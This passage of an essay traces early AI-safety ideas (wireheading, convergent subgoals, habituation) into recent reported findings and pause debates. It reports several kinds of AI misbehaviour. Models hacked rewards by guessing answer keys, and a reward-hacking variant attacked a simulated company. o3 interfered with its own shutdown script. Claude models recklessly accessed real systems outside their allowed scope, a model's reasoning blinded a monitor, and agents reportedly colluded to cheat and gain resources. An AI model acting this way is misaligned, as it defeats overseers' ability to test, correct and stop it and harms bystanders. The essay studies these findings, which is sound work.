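But the paper has documented links to the older work. It cites Bostrom's book and credits MIRI with having studied some of the same problems, including wireheading, in a more philosophical way. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, had already worked on MIRI's questions, and Soares and Fallenstein cite his sketch of how an AI might work out what a person would want after more thought. Their agenda also includes the problem of giving an AI a low impact on the world, which is close to the problem of side effects, and cites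 earlier work on low impact by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Both documents use the same real case, a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a program that evolves circuits was supposed to produce an oscillator but instead produced a radio that picked up oscillating signals from nearby computers.

*Concrete Problems* took some of its questions from the earlier writing, but not its methods. Amodei and his co-authors wanted experiments on systems that people could build in 2016, and they did not need supergoals or proofs about self-modification. This made the problems accessible to researchers who disliked the talk of superintelligence. Machine-learning researchers would probably have arrived at reward hacking without the earlier writers, though this is impossible to know, because engineers kept encountering it. Lenat had found it in Eurisko before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote about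 AI.

### Reward hacking and wireheading

Developers now train language models partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, often using a program or another model to check whether they have succeeded. A model that hacks the reward passes this check without doing the work, perhaps by guessing the expected answer. This is more like the case of Eurisko's heuristic, which rose through the system because the scoring favoured it. It isn't wireheading in the strictest sense, because the model need not touch the mechanism that delivers its reward.

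In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment that includes figures on a related habit, in which a model recognises a rule and then justifies breaking it. Late in the training of Claude Mythos 5, automatic classifiers flagged about 2% of episodes. In 42% of the flagged episodes across its training, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation, and in another 16% it guessed what the answer key contained.

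The same assessment describes an experiment on what such habits can lead to. Anthropic's researchers gave models a security exercise that they could complete only by attacking an outside company, which was simulated. Eight ordinary Claude models never attacked it, but a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that the researchers had trained to be more willing to hack rewards did so in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%.

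A tendency to cheat on tests had apparently become a willingness to attack a bystander, at least in a simulation that Anthropic describes as simplified. In Eurisko the damage was limited to the list of credits, and Lenat could remove the rule that caused it, whereas a trained network has no separate rule to remove. The result is also relevant to habituation, the worry that a useful habit will outlast its purpose. Yudkowsky replied in 2001 that an AI would see no sense in giving itself such a habit, but these models got theirs from training. However, the researchers trained the variant this way on purpose, so its 38% is weak evidence of how often ordinary training would have the same effect.

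### Shutdown tests and convergent subgoals

In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, tested whether language models would resist being turned off, as Omohundro's chess robot would. Its researchers gave the models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's model o3 interfered with the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions also told it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100 runs.

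The 79 runs fit Omohundro's argument, since a model can't finish its problems on a computer that is off. But the instructions were ambiguous, because they asked the model to finish the problems and also announced a shutdown that would prevent it. When Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with instructions that gave the shutdown priority, o3 stopped interfering. Clearer instructions would probably not remove a strong desire to survive. The experiment is better evidence that a model may treat shutdown as one more obstacle to its task, which was all Omohundro's argument required, and that a clear instruction can change what the model treats as its task.

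The incidents that Anthropic assessed include a small natural example of a convergent subgoal. One model needed a phone number to register an account, and looked for money to pay for it. When that failed, it found a free way to register. Nobody had given it the goal of getting money, which was useful only as a means to register. The model did not go on to accumulate resources without limit, the behavior that makes convergent subgoals frightening, and Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents of goals beyond the assigned task.

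In a more alarming case, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that groups of AI agents at OpenAI cooperated during the summer of 2026 to cheat on tasks, get resources and internet access, and investigate their own mortality, and that some took "self-sacrificial action". If so, this is hard to reconcile with a simple theory of self-preservation but consistent with Omohundro's, in which an AI protects itself only so far as that serves its goals.

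### Whether small errors gave warning

Yudkowsky expected programmers to see many harmless errors before a serious one. Anthropic's assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up error had connected them. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three of these incidents. After a longer investigation, the company concluded that the models had ignored evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

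The order of events supports Yudkowsky. Anthropic had reported milder forms of both faults in documents on earlier models. One model, for example, had justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical. The company says the incidents were a more severe form of known failures.

Yet Anthropic couldn't tell from the small errors how serious the next ones would be. Its checks before release didn't reveal misalignment this severe, because it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only in August. A first search of about 141,000 records missed it, and a later one covered about 481 million. Yudkowsky's argument depends on programmers noticing the errors, which is much harder when models produce more records than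 people can read.

Anthropic also discounted a warning. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, but trained only one of them on tasks designed to teach it when to stop. The other version did slightly worse on safety tests, by a margin no larger than the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more usable, so the company released it, a decision it now calls a mistake. The choice wasn't obviously careless at the time, because anyone who treats every small decline as an emergency will never release anything. But small errors are useful as warnings only if people can distinguish them from noise.

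The incidents do not match the Nightmare Scenario, in which an AI hides its fault, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done. But the reasoning of Mythos 5 still misled one of the company's automatic monitors, which suggests that an AI can weaken its overseers' evidence without planning to deceive them. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions, compared with about 50% when the model's reasoning was removed.

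Later results are more encouraging. In a reconstruction of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. People did learn from the error, as Yudkowsky expected. But the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the 30% means outside a test. The improvement is also uncertain, because good behaviour in a recognisable test is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere.

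### Which entries need hand-written goals

Since the change to trained networks, the failures described in *Creating Friendly AI* have remained more relevant than its remedies, most of which assume that programmers can find a goal inside the machine, read its value and trace where it came from.

| 2001 entry or remedy | Does it need explicit goals? | Nearest equivalent in trained models |
|---|---|---|
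| Wireheading | No | Reward hacking |
| Convergent subgoals | No | Looking for money or access that a task requires |
| Habituation | No | Habits from flawed training tasks that appear elsewhere |
| Missed consequences | No | Recklessness about harm outside the task |
| Subgoal stomp from an outdated stored value | Yes | None, as there is no separate stored value to update |
| Programmer affirmations with stated probabilities | Yes | Written instructions and training examples |
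| Causal validity semantics | Yes | None in general use |

Yudkowsky proposed correcting an outdated subgoal by tracing it back to the supergoal, but developers of a language model have no such path to follow. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos 5, the results only "weakly suggested" that what the model said about its situation sometimes differed from its internal state. If experts can't tell with confidence whether a model believes it is in a simulation, they can't check whether a typing error produced one of its goals.

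In the broader form of subgoal stomp, a machine damages what its task was meant to serve. This can happen however the machine stores its goals. For example, a security exercise is meant to make computer systems safer, so a model that breaks into a real company to complete one defeats the purpose of the exercise.

Developers now correct models by training them on more examples, without locating the fault. Anthropic took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more tasks that rewarded it for stopping appropriately. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, its median score for biased reasoning fell from 6 to 2. The released model had a median of 4. This achieves some of what Yudkowsky wanted from programmer affirmations, which his AI would have taken as evidence about what is right, but the training changes what the model does whether or not it treats the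 correction as evidence.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom now recommend

Yudkowsky wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* says his institute, MIRI, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI's reason, given in *The Problem*, is that it expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 would still let people use current AI that is safe.

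This reverses his earlier view. In 2001 he ridiculed the idea that the world could give up AI, and the institute wrote in its 2010 summary that the benefits of AI and competition between countries would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce. Those difficulties remain, but he changed his view because he lost hope in the alternative, which was for careful researchers to solve the problem first. MIRI now collects statements by Chinese officials as evidence that China would be willing to cooperate.

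The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose would have no fixed end, but Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to manage the transition.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths. In his model, which counts only people now alive, the best course is often to move quickly and then pause for months or a few years once a capable system exists. He expects safety research to progress fastest when researchers can study such a system directly. Long delays are best only if the initial risk is very high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if research is fast, while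 waiting achieves little if it is very slow.

One version of the model includes safety tests, and shows how much the recommendation depends on them. Bostrom supposes that a new system's chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, an average of 50%. A system with a risk of r passes each test with probability 1 − r. Ignoring any safety work between tests, the average risk after a pass is:

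sum of r × (1 − r) ÷ sum of (1 − r) = 0.685 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 20%

After a second pass, the average is about 12%. The tests are informative because dangerous systems usually fail them. If a dangerous system could recognise a test and always pass, the average would stay at 50% no matter how many tests it took. Anthropic's experience lies between these two cases, since its tests had detected mild versions of the faults but missed their severity. This makes a pause for testing less valuable than in Bostrom's model, though it doesn't show that a ban would work better.

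Bostrom thinks the best kind of pause is one in which the leading developer uses its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he admits that current leads are only a few months. He also sees a place for a short agreement between the United States and China, with inspectors to check that the largest computing centres are idle.

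Bostrom is much more wary of a long ban. It might drive development into secret programmes or less cooperative countries, let cheaper computers accumulate so that progress resumes with a dangerous jump, or require a worldwide system of control that becomes totalitarian. In 2002 Bostrom was the one who would have used force to restrain a dangerous technology, though he meant nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky was the one who warned that work would continue wherever a ban didn't reach.

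Haggstrom, a Swedish critic, reads the 2026 paper as a case for rushing ahead and finds that position abhorrent. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself imply any particular policy. In a note with an online version of the paper, he adds that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall. He wrote that his postponed analysis of existential risk and future generations "might never get done".
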